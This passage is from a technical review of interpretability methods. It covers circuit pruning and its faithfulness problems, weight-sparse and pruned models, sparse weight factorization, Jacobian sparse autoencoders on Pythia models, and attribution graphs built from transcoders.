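The last mismatch appeared on new inputs. In the data for the two-name task, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. Drori reports that the full model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so the model must have been using the first name. Pruning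 with the same settings could therefore produce circuits that disagree completely outside the training examples.

Normalization makes this kind of error more likely. Deleting units shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization step scales it back up, so a few units that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can determine the circuit's answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their values from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the model with 3,072 residual channels also handled same-gender names better, but those from the model with 1,024 channels handled them worse, so the correction doesn't solve the problem by itself.

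Drori set deleted units to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 units, and Drori says in hindsight that it may have been more faithful. A commenter on the post was surprised, because averages had generally given smaller circuits in their group's experiments. Drori criticizes only the pruning method and doesn't conclude that weight-sparse training is a mistake.

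In an appendix, Gao and colleagues defend fixing deleted units at their averages. They accept that doing this to many units can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, but they argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for units deleted at random, but training a mask means searching a vast number of combinations for those that lower the task loss, so it can find the rare ones that help. Drori's nonsense task shows that such combinations exist when deleted units are set to zero, though it doesn't establish how common they are when units are set to their averages.

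According to the same appendix, the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness. That test requires that any supposedly irrelevant unit's activation can be replaced with one from other text, and that any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing can be swapped, without hurting performance. The circuits passed the swapping test on only some tasks, and early results suggested that replacing irrelevant activations with ones from other text was a much harder test than replacing them with averages.

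The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger than a low task loss alone. The researchers used it to predict mistakes the full model would make on inputs not used for pruning, and the model made them. A circuit created accidentally by pruning would be unlikely to pass this test, and Drori's two-name circuits failed a similar one.

Another commenter, who had seen the same problem when pruning other kinds of graphs, proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unselected units to delete. In the example with "is", the adversary would restore the unit that lowers the logit, and the false circuit would stop working. Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group makes it use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs.

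### Pruning a model after training

Training a sparse model from the start takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to delete the weakest weights from a dense model. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, tested whether this makes DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, more interpretable. The pruning method scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and deletes those with the lowest scores. Two further passes through the training images then recover some of the lost accuracy. With 70% of the weights deleted, the model classified 80.4% of images correctly, compared with 83.7% before pruning.

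Zhang extracted circuits for 100 image categories with learned masks like those of Gao and colleagues. The pruned model's circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's, but the pruned model has 3.3 times fewer weights, so each circuit uses a larger share of the remaining weights. The pruned model's circuits also used 41.6% of the units, compared with 29.0% for the dense model's. Zhang argues that pruning limits what each unit can do, so the model spreads the same computation over more of them.

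Pruning did not make the units themselves easier to interpret. Zhang took the 50 most important neurons for each of 1,000 categories in an early, a middle and a late layer, and measured how specific they were to categories. This specificity did not change consistently at any level of pruning. SAE features from the last layer showed no lasting improvement either. Maps of which pixels mattered to a classification became somewhat more accurate with light pruning, but at 70% pruning, one of the two accuracy measures was worse than with light pruning and the other was better.

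This is good evidence that sparse weights don't automatically lead to meaningful units. It is weaker evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues, which had up to 99.9% of their weights at zero and learned their units under that constraint. Removing 70% of the weights from a finished model still leaves hundreds of connections per unit, and brief further training gives the model little opportunity to reorganize.

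### Connecting sparse weights to an existing model

Gao and colleagues tried to explain a dense model by training a weight-sparse one alongside it. Before each attention and MLP sublayer, an encoder maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder does the reverse. This encoder-decoder pair, called a bridge, is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

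Even if the bridges translate accurately at each layer, the two models could still compute their next layers differently, so the training also runs hybrids of the two. A hybrid starts in one model, crosses a bridge at some layer and finishes in the other, and it is trained to match the dense model's output. Each of the L layers could come from either model, which gives 2^L possible hybrids, but the researchers trained only those with a single crossing.

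They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They computed how the channel's activation would change if a double quote were replaced with a single one, and used the bridge to turn this change into a direction in the dense model. Adding that direction made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

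These experiments establish that some channels of the sparse model correspond to directions the dense model uses, but not that the dense model has the same connections between those directions. The researchers call the results preliminary. Since a sparse copy of a frontier model would cost too much to train, they suggest training a sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

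Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each index in the dimension shared by A and B defines a new unit. Unit i reads a few inputs through A_i, the i-th column of A, and writes to a few outputs through row i of B. Its activation on an input vector h is h · A_i, and the layer's output is the sum of what all the units write. The algorithm alternates between improving A and improving B to match the outputs of W on a sample of real activations, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries.

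On one MLP matrix in GPT2-small, this method needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, while transcoders and another trained method needed about a million. At equal accuracy, the new units also gave circuits with fewer edges on all four tasks tested. The results were similar for larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Comparing edge counts inherently favors the method, because each unit in an ordinary dense factorization of that GPT2-small matrix connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, and so has 3,840 edges. Two exact dense factorizations needed more edges than the sparse one. This confirms that the advantage comes from the sparse factors and not merely from splitting the matrix, but it doesn't show that the units are more meaningful.

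Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT2-small at once and compared the resulting model with one trained from scratch following Gao and colleagues. Both models had about 26.8 million nonzero weights.

| Model | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factorized, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Weight-sparse from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

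The fine-tuning changes only the values of the nonzero entries, so the connections stay the same. The token counts exclude the original training of GPT2-small. On two tasks, the circuits of the fine-tuned factorized model and the model trained from scratch were of similar size. On the other two, deleting the factorized model's circuits hurt its performance, but deleting the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it, so that model did not depend on them.

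Factorization therefore takes little compute to produce sparse connections, but it isn't yet a substitute for the readable circuits of Gao and colleagues. Only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the model trained from scratch lacked their limit on active units. The factorized units also read from and write to the residual coordinates of an ordinary model. Those coordinates have no special status, so writing to only a few of them is less meaningful. To check what the units respond to, Yan and colleagues labeled six units from a circuit for the greater-than task, and four seemed to involve numbers, quantities or measurements.

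### Masking virtual weights between features

Drori's transcoder experiment keeps learned features as the units and makes the connections between them sparse. At each layer of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, Drori trained a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs and an SAE for the output of the attention heads, each with 4,096 features.

In an ordinary replacement model, feature j receives a contribution from every active earlier feature. Drori multiplies each virtual weight V_ij by a mask entry M_ij that is either 0 or 1:

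input to j = sum over earlier features i of M_ij × V_ij × (activation of i)

Training optimizes the mask and the features together, again replacing the step from 0 to 1 with a smooth slope. After training, the mask is the same for every input. The mask doesn't cover the direct contribution that every feature receives from the initial residual stream.

Each training step computes the features twice, once from the original model's activations (the ordinary pass) and once from only the inputs that the mask lets through (the sparse pass). In the sparse pass, each layer therefore depends on the results of the previous ones. The loss is the sum of four terms: the two passes' reconstruction errors, a term that keeps the sparse pass faithful to the ordinary one, and a penalty on the number of connections.

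Without the ordinary pass, errors in the first layers of the sparse pass would accumulate early in training and leave the later layers with little to learn from. The sparse pass could also learn to produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the original model's. The ordinary pass makes this harder because its features are computed directly from the original activations.

The method addresses two problems with filtering. It keeps a connection if removing it would hurt the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, instead of relying on a dataset average. It can therefore keep a connection that holds another feature inactive, even though a score based on co-activation would give that connection zero. It should also remove large weights between features that never interact, because those weights add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

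Drori examined features from a run with a median of about 100 connections per active feature. Many of the features and connections made sense. For instance, a feature for biographies received input from similar features, which received input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Others didn't make sense, such as a strong connection from a feature that fires after words like "digital" and "visual" to one that fires after the letter "y".

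The reconstruction error was high but fell as the number of connections grew. Even without masking, it was higher than for ordinary SAEs and transcoders, because errors in one layer carry over to the next. Many features also died, meaning they never fired on about a million test tokens. About as many died in the ordinary pass as in standard dictionaries, so Drori suspects a basic flaw in the training setup. More died in the sparse pass, which may be a separate problem.

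A feature for capitalized words after "of" shows why 100 connections may be too many. It had 169 incoming connections, and most seemed to come from features for "of" in different contexts, where one feature for "of" would have been enough. Turner and colleagues described the same difficulty with their example of tokens that end and begin words, and here the penalty on connections did not make training find the broader unit. Drori expects clear benefits only for features with fewer than about 20 connections, and doubts that these results reveal much more than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAE features would, a comparison the post doesn't include.

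The method would also be hard to scale. Each mask between two dictionaries of 4,096 features has about 17 million entries, and with a million features per dictionary it would have a trillion. Drori suggests choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature beforehand, based on which features activate together. That would save memory, but the method would again depend on co-activation and might miss inhibitory connections.

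The sparse pass takes its attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model, so it can't run without that model and doesn't explain where the heads attend. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have an advantage here because their circuits include the units that determine attention.

Drori compares the masks with the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues, which train for sparse local derivatives. A mask fixes which features are connected across all inputs, while sparse derivatives allow each feature to depend strongly on only a few others at any one token, and those few can change at the next token. The mask is stricter because a feature that needs different inputs in different contexts must keep connections to all of them. Drori considers both kinds of sparsity useful and doesn't argue that the stricter one is correct.

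## Training for sparse local derivatives

The alternative to Drori's fixed masks is to train for a Jacobian that is sparse on each token. A Jacobian describes only small changes at one input, so further tests are needed to tell whether the resulting connections hold for larger changes or on other inputs.

### Rotating the units to fit the Jacobian

An early method kept the number of units the same and changed only their directions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for directions in each layer that interact with as few directions as possible in the next.

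The method works backwards from the last layer. In each layer, it finds the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the next on many inputs, stacks these Jacobians into one tall matrix, and aligns the units with the matrix's right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer, and the method drops those with almost no effect.

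If there were only one input and both layers could be rotated freely, using the Jacobian's singular vectors as bases would make it diagonal, so each unit would affect exactly one unit in the next layer. But the Jacobian differs between inputs, so choosing a single rotation for all of them requires a compromise. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that their choice gives the sparsest Jacobians.

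In five training runs on a small image classifier, the method's units always needed fewer connections than plain principal components to keep the classifier's accuracy. In the run studied most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. The method also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that it represents this distinction. On small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the method beat principal components across the attention layer in all five runs, but across the MLP in only three.

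On GPT2-small, the improvement was slight. With either the new units or principal components, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. The new units were no easier to interpret than the principal components, although a few in both sets track a token's position. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more units than the layer has dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, with more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

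### Two autoencoders and one penalty

Farnik and colleagues remove that limit by applying the idea to SAE features. Their Jacobian SAEs are a pair of TopK SAEs, one trained on an MLP's input x and the other on its output y. To describe the MLP in terms of features, they combine four steps into one function:

f_s(s_x) = e_y(f(d_x(TopK(s_x))))

Here s_x is the list of input feature activations. TopK keeps the k largest, and the first SAE's decoder d_x turns them into an approximation of x. The MLP f processes this approximation, and the second SAE's encoder e_y turns the MLP's output into output features, also keeping only the k largest activations.

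The entry J_ij of this function's Jacobian is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The training loss adds up the size of these entries:

loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) × (sum of |J_ij| over all pairs)

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. TopK already limits the number of active features, so the loss needs no penalty on activations. The third term is the average absolute value of the k² Jacobian entries that can be nonzero, multiplied by a coefficient λ. It pushes an entry of 0.01 toward zero as strongly as one of 0.3, whereas a penalty on squares would mostly shrink the large entries and leave many small ones. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary SAEs independently, which is a natural baseline.

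Training could shrink the derivatives without making them sparser by rescaling the features, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step.

The first version of the method also fed the reconstructed input x̂ through the MLP to produce the second SAE's training data. This made training unstable, because the data changed whenever the first SAE did and were meaningless early in training. The final version feeds the real input through the MLP to produce this data.

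The method sparsifies the connections across one MLP for whatever text the SAEs process. It needs no task-specific examples, unlike the masks that Gao and colleagues train to find a circuit for one behavior at a time.

### The closed form

With 32,000 input features and 32,000 output features, the Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries, so training computes only the k × k block for each token's active input and output features.

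Even for this small block, standard software for computing derivatives would have to run backwards through the function k times. Farnik and colleagues instead derived a formula for the kind of MLP that GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, in which each neuron applies a smooth function φ to a single number. Let W_1 and W_2 be the MLP's input and output weights. Let D contain the decoder vectors of the k active input features, and E the encoder vectors of the k active output features. The block is then

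J_active = (E W_2) · G · (W_1 D)

where G is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of φ at each neuron's current pre-activation. Each entry of the block is a sum over neurons:

J_ij = sum over neurons n of (weight from n to output feature i) × (slope at n) × (weight from input feature j to n)

This is the same sum over hidden units as in the three-input network, with slopes in place of on-off gates. Evaluating the formula takes three matrix multiplications and a few scalar operations.

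On Pythia-70m, the Jacobian penalty adds only about 10% to training time. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, or about 66 minutes for two.

### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs with k = 32 on three models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. The main results are from layer 15 of the largest, Pythia-410m, where each SAE has 65,536 features.

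The penalty makes many of the derivatives between active features small but not exactly zero, so the researchers counted how many exceeded a threshold. Over 10 million tokens, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer derivatives above the threshold than ordinary SAEs did, for a range of thresholds.

The coefficient λ sets the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. To measure accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. For Pythia-410m, the best tradeoff came with λ at about 0.5, where accuracy was only slightly worse than for ordinary SAEs and the Jacobian was much sparser. For Pythia-70m, the best value was about 1. Larger values of λ worsened every measure of accuracy. Nearly all the damage was in the output SAE, and the researchers leave the cause to future work.

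Features from Jacobian SAEs and ordinary SAEs scored similarly on a test of interpretability. In the test, one language model described each feature from text that activates it strongly, and another used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. The test scores features individually, so it doesn't measure whether the connections between them make sense.

The number of entries above a threshold can also fall because the whole Jacobian shrinks, not because it becomes sparser. Suppose a Jacobian has one entry of 0.3 and nine of 0.02. Dividing every entry by three reduces the number above 0.01 from ten to one, although the pattern is the same. To rule this out, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms, which measure overall size but give different weight to the largest entries. Dividing every entry by three would reduce all the norms by the same factor, whereas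 setting the nine small entries to zero would reduce the sum from 0.48 to 0.3 but leave the maximum unchanged. On Pythia-70m, the Jacobians mostly became sparser, and they also shrank slightly overall.

### The re-initialization control

Earlier research had found that ordinary SAEs score about as well for interpretability on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one. This is worrying for any method based on SAEs, because a random transformer has learned nothing for an SAE to explain. Farnik and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of SAE on models with randomly reset weights.

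The Jacobians were considerably sparser in the trained models than in untrained ones. The difference was fairly small for ordinary SAEs and much larger for Jacobian SAEs, because the penalty had more effect on the trained models. The researchers take this as evidence that models learn sparse computation and that Jacobian SAEs can detect it.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it could be because it uses fixed thresholds. If training an MLP mainly reduced the scale of its output, all its derivatives would shrink, and fewer would exceed 0.01. The comparison of norms shows that the penalty makes a Jacobian sparser, but Farnik and colleagues don't report the same comparison between trained and random models. A measure that ignores scale, such as the share of the total carried by the largest 5% of entries, would be a stronger test.

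### Testing larger changes

Omitting a connection from a circuit diagram implies that even a large change in the input feature would not affect the output feature. A derivative near zero establishes this only if the relationship between the two features is linear, so Farnik and colleagues tested how often such relationships are linear.

Their test of subtracting 1 from an input feature, which matched the derivative for 97.7% of pairs, checks only a single step. They also varied one input feature from 0 to at least 5, kept all the others at their values for that token, and plotted the output feature. In a sample of 10,000 such curves:

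| Shape of the curve | Share |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 88% |
| Zero up to a threshold, then a jump to a straight line | 10% |
| Neither | 2% |

Most curves in the last group bend slowly, so the slope at one point is still a reasonable guide to the rest of the curve. Jacobian SAEs also had a higher share of straight lines than ordinary SAEs. The share is probably high overall because one feature out of 32 moves each neuron only a short way along its curve.

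The threshold curves cause most of the failures. On Pythia-70m, 97.5% of pairs behaved as the derivative predicted, 0.4% were scattered outliers, and 2.1% formed a cluster with a derivative near zero but a large real effect. In a typical case from this cluster, the input feature was just above the value where the curve jumps, so subtracting 1 switched the output feature off.

TopK is the only step in the function that can produce such a jump. If the derivative is near zero, the output feature's own score hardly changes, so the feature probably drops out because another feature's score has risen past it. This explanation fits Li's experiments, in which zeroing one feature usually changed which features the next SAE selected.

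A share of 2.1% is about 21 of the 1,024 pairs on each token. Omitting 21 connections that matter is a serious error in a circuit that is supposed to keep only a few dozen per token.

### Straight lines with different slopes

Both checks change one feature and hold the others fixed, so they test whether the slope is constant along one line through the space of inputs. The slope may be different along a parallel line, where the other features have different values. For example, suppose an output feature depends on two input features:

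y = 1 + ReLU(a + 10b − 5)

When b = 0, y equals 1 for every a from 0 to 5, which is a straight line with slope 0. When b = 1, y equals a + 6, a straight line with slope 1. Both curves would pass the linearity test. But a researcher who saw only inputs with b = 0 would conclude that a is not connected to y, and even a large change to a would not reveal the mistake.

An appendix to the paper provides some evidence on how much the slopes vary in practice. For each pair of features in three Jacobian SAEs, it gives the average size of the derivative and its standard deviation over all the tokens in 10,000 documents on which both features were active. The medians over all pairs are:

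| Model | Size of derivative | Standard deviation | Tokens with both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 3 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 2 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 | 6 |

The standard deviation is about a quarter of the derivative's size in the two smaller models and almost two-fifths in the largest. The derivatives therefore seem to vary moderately, which gives some support to describing a connection with one number. But the typical pair of features was active together on only two to six tokens, too few to show how the derivative behaves in unusual contexts. The figures also exclude tokens on which either feature was inactive, including those on which the input feature may have kept the output feature off.

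Farnik and colleagues accept that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply a sparse computational graph, but they think the linearity tests and the re-initialization control together justify treating it as a good approximation of one. This is reasonable for a given token, apart from the jumps. It is less reasonable across all inputs, because the penalty doesn't stop different tokens from using different pairs.

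*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden variables that generate observed data. It uses a more general definition of dependence, in which an observed variable depends on a hidden one if its derivative with respect to the hidden one is nonzero for at least one possible input. This corresponds to the global patterns that Hill and Dalle compute for software. The paper proves that a model which fits the data and keeps this set of dependences sparse can recover which hidden variables several observations share and which belong to only one. If the dependences are varied enough, the model can recover every hidden variable.

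The proof doesn't directly cover Jacobian SAEs, though it would strongly justify training on sparse derivatives if it did. It assumes that different values of the hidden variables always produce different observations. A decoder that maps 65,536 features to the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410m can satisfy this assumption only if the features are restricted to sparse combinations. The theory also concerns the step from hidden variables to data, whereas Jacobian SAEs have learned features on both sides of the MLP.

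### What the strongest connections look like

To find out what the connections mean, Farnik and colleagues took the 32 pairs of features with the largest average derivatives and collected text on which the derivative was highest. They describe the pairs as generally interpretable, and give examples from Pythia-410m:

| Input feature | Output feature | Largest derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First part of a negative contraction, such as "didn" before "'t" | The same | 0.40 |
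| "There" (weakly), and "may" or "would" after it (strongly) | Both "there" and the verb | 0.33 |
| Parts of German names | The same | 0.28 |
| "Non-" | The same | 0.25 |

In three of these four pairs, the two features respond to the same thing, so the MLP is probably strengthening or adjusting a concept already in its input. This is real computation, but not a very informative example. Learning how a model forms a new concept from several others would require looking at output features with several strong inputs, but these examples show only one input at a time.

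The examples also show that a large derivative doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. In one passage with "there", the derivative peaked at 0.33, but the input feature never rose above 0.57, so it could contribute at most about 0.19 to an output feature that reached 4.7. In a passage with "didn", the derivative reached 0.40 and the input feature 19.4, so it could contribute up to 7.7 to an output feature that peaked at 6.2. The two connections have similar peak derivatives, but the second can contribute 40 times as much.

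The researchers had expected the derivative to be large when the two features were strongly active, but on a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, the correlations were mostly about 0.1. They conclude that interpreting the pairs properly is a subtle problem and leave it for later work.

Farnik and colleagues argue that a transcoder feature indicates that the MLP does something related to a concept, while a connection between Jacobian SAEs shows which input features the MLP used to compute an output feature. They say this difference is too large for a meaningful numerical comparison of the two methods yet. Without one, users have no evidence about which method gives the more useful circuit for the same behavior.

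### An independent benchmark

A sparse Jacobian is useful if it lets a researcher remove connections without changing what the model does. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the 262,144 connections between the two SAEs by integrated gradients, kept the strongest n, and measured how far the model's output moved from the original. Repeating this for many values of n gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer connections are enough to approximate the original output.

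They tried 12 values of the penalty at each layer and used the best, which favors Jacobian SAEs. Even so, these SAEs beat ordinary TopK SAEs at only two of the four layers. In a second version of the test, Fillingham and colleagues compared the pruned model with the unpruned model that uses the same SAEs, which largely removes the effect of reconstruction errors. The table gives the change in area relative to ordinary SAEs, with the best penalty for each test:

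| Layer | Compared with the original model | Compared with the same SAEs, unpruned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +602% | −77% |
| 1 | −25% | −81% |
| 2 | −10% | −91% |
| 3 | +14% | +46% |

At the first three layers, the penalty concentrated the computation in fewer connections but made the SAEs less accurate, which canceled much or all of the gain. The clearest case is layer 2, where the largest penalty gave the best result in the second test but more than doubled the area in the first. At layer 3, the penalty failed on both tests.

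The increase at layer 0 looks large because the original area was tiny. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but adding up the layer scores in their appendix gives only about 1%. Either figure is far smaller than one would expect from the drop in large derivatives on the Pythia models. The result also comes from a tiny model, so it may not carry over to the Pythia models.

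### Beyond a single MLP

Fillingham and colleagues also extended the closed form to include the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the MLP unchanged. The block becomes

J_active = E D + E W_2 G W_1 H D

where H contains the slopes of the normalization step. The first term, E D, consists of virtual weights between the active features, so a penalty on this Jacobian acts on fixed connections as well as on those that depend on the input.

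This formula requires a normalization step that treats each coordinate separately. Standard layer normalization divides every coordinate by a number that depends on all of them, which makes its Jacobian too large to compute at every training step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned their model to use a normalization step based on tanh instead. Attention is harder still, because each position can depend on every earlier one. For GPT2-small with its full context of 1,024 tokens, they estimate that a single attention layer's Jacobian would need more than two terabytes of memory.

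Their alternative, the staircase SAE, uses no derivatives in training. Each layer's SAE can reuse all the features of earlier layers and adds some new ones, so a feature that merely passes through the residual stream can keep the same unit. Across whole transformer blocks, this improved the area per possible connection by 63% but made the total area 29% worse. The per-connection result looks better partly because staircase SAEs have more features, and thus more possible connections. The total area seems more relevant, since a reader has to follow the actual connections.

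Another gap is that most recent language models use gated MLPs, for which the original closed form doesn't work. *Chaos in reason* (2026) differentiates the most common version, called SwiGLU, token by token. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, p and q, and its activation is SiLU(p) × q, where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The product rule then gives the neuron's derivative with respect to an input feature:

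SiLU′(p) × q × (weight from the feature to p) + SiLU(p) × (weight from the feature to q)

Replacing the old slope and incoming weight with this gives a new closed form with the same k × k block. It takes four matrix multiplications instead of three, which supports what Farnik and colleagues expected, that the extension would be fairly easy. No results seem to have been published for Jacobian SAEs on gated MLPs, so it is unknown whether their derivatives can be made as sparse.

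The linearity tests would be less reassuring for such models. If a feature affects only q, with a weight of 1, the neuron's activation is a straight-line function of that feature, with slope SiLU(p). The slope is 3.93 when p = 4 and −0.07 when p = −4. Other features determine p, so the same connection can be strong on one token and nearly absent on the next while passing the test on both.

More recent methods use derivatives differently or avoid them. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) computes one average Jacobian for a layer of Gemma-2-2B from 1,000 short prompts and uses it for every SAE trained at that layer. This Jacobian describes how directions in the layer affect the model's final block, and it doesn't make connections between features sparse. Averaging also hides differences between inputs, since a derivative that is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

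*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the features of each layer to predict the sparse features of the next. Like the Local Interaction Basis, the method starts at the output and works backwards, but it allows more features than dimensions. Training rewards features for being useful to the next layer but doesn't directly penalize the number of connections, so an accurate prediction could still depend on many features.

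## Explaining one output with an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the units that were active on the prompt, and each edge measures how much one node contributed to another. The graph only has to explain a single prediction, whereas Jacobian SAEs have to keep their connections sparse over millions of tokens. Researchers can therefore leave out every inactive feature and treat anything the model computed for this prompt, such as an attention pattern, as a constant.

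### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built an early version of the attribution graph from derivatives. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70m. At each place, the activation vector is a sum of features plus an error, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. These features and errors are the nodes of the circuit.

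To find the nodes that matter for a behavior, the researchers compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They also chose a metric m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node a is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but the node takes its value from the second. Measuring this for every node would take one run per node, so they estimated it with a derivative:

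effect of a ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a on the second prompt − a on the first)

If there is no second prompt, they compare each feature's activation with zero, which gives the attribution with its sign reversed. A feature with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero. This is why so few features had a nonzero attribution in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which also compared pairs of prompts.

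For an edge from node u to node d, the estimate has one more factor:

effect of the edge ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u on the second prompt − u on the first)

When Marks and colleagues compute the effect of an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract the part that passes through attention and MLP nodes, because those nodes have edges of their own. They then average the effects over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes and edges above a threshold. A single derivative was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps.

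On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while reproducing half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the advantage of features over neurons. Some of the nodes are errors, each a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits for the same kind of task by using the neurons' own activations.

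The researchers labeled one circuit in detail, for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". To keep the labeling manageable, they raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left, which accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues also used their method to repair a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers read text that activates each of the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the features were meaningful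 and that the method found the relevant ones. It provides little evidence about the edges, because the repair used only the nodes.

### Building a local replacement model

The edges in these circuits pass through the real MLPs, so they are estimates that hold for small changes. Ameisen and colleagues wanted edges they could compute exactly, so they started from a cross-layer transcoder. Replacing all the MLPs with its features gives a model that can run on its own, but errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

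To explain a particular output, they therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which each normalization step rescales the stream, and use these values as constants in the local model. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it.

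The error terms give the local model exactly the same activations and logits as the original, however bad the transcoder is. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals the original function at one point but can differ from it everywhere else.

### Computing the edges

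The graph has four types of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the logits of the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a feature t is an activation times a weight, as in the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

The weight w_st is now a sum over more routes, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and what it writes can reach the target directly or through one or more attention heads.

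One backward pass through the original model, starting from the target's encoder vector, gives the weights from all earlier nodes at once, without listing the routes. The pass blocks derivatives at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization factors. The compute needed for a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The transcoder has no biases, so the edges into a feature must add up to its pre-activation:

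h_t = sum of all edges into t

For example, a feature with a pre-activation of 5 might receive 4 from an earlier feature (an activation of 2 times a weight of 2), 2.5 from a token and −1.5 from an error term. Any other sum would mean there was a mistake in the code. The feature is active if its pre-activation h_t exceeds a threshold learned in training.

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher who traces a path back to an error term has to stop there.

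### Pruning by influence

An edge in this graph measures a contribution to the node it points to, whereas an edge in the graphs of Marks and colleagues measures an effect on the output. A large edge can therefore lead to a feature that hardly affects the answer. To find out which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues add up the contributions along all paths from each node to the logits.

They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all the edges into the same target. The result is a matrix A that contains each source's share of each target's input. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of A² give the total strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum of them all:

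B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum always ends because edges only run forward through the model.

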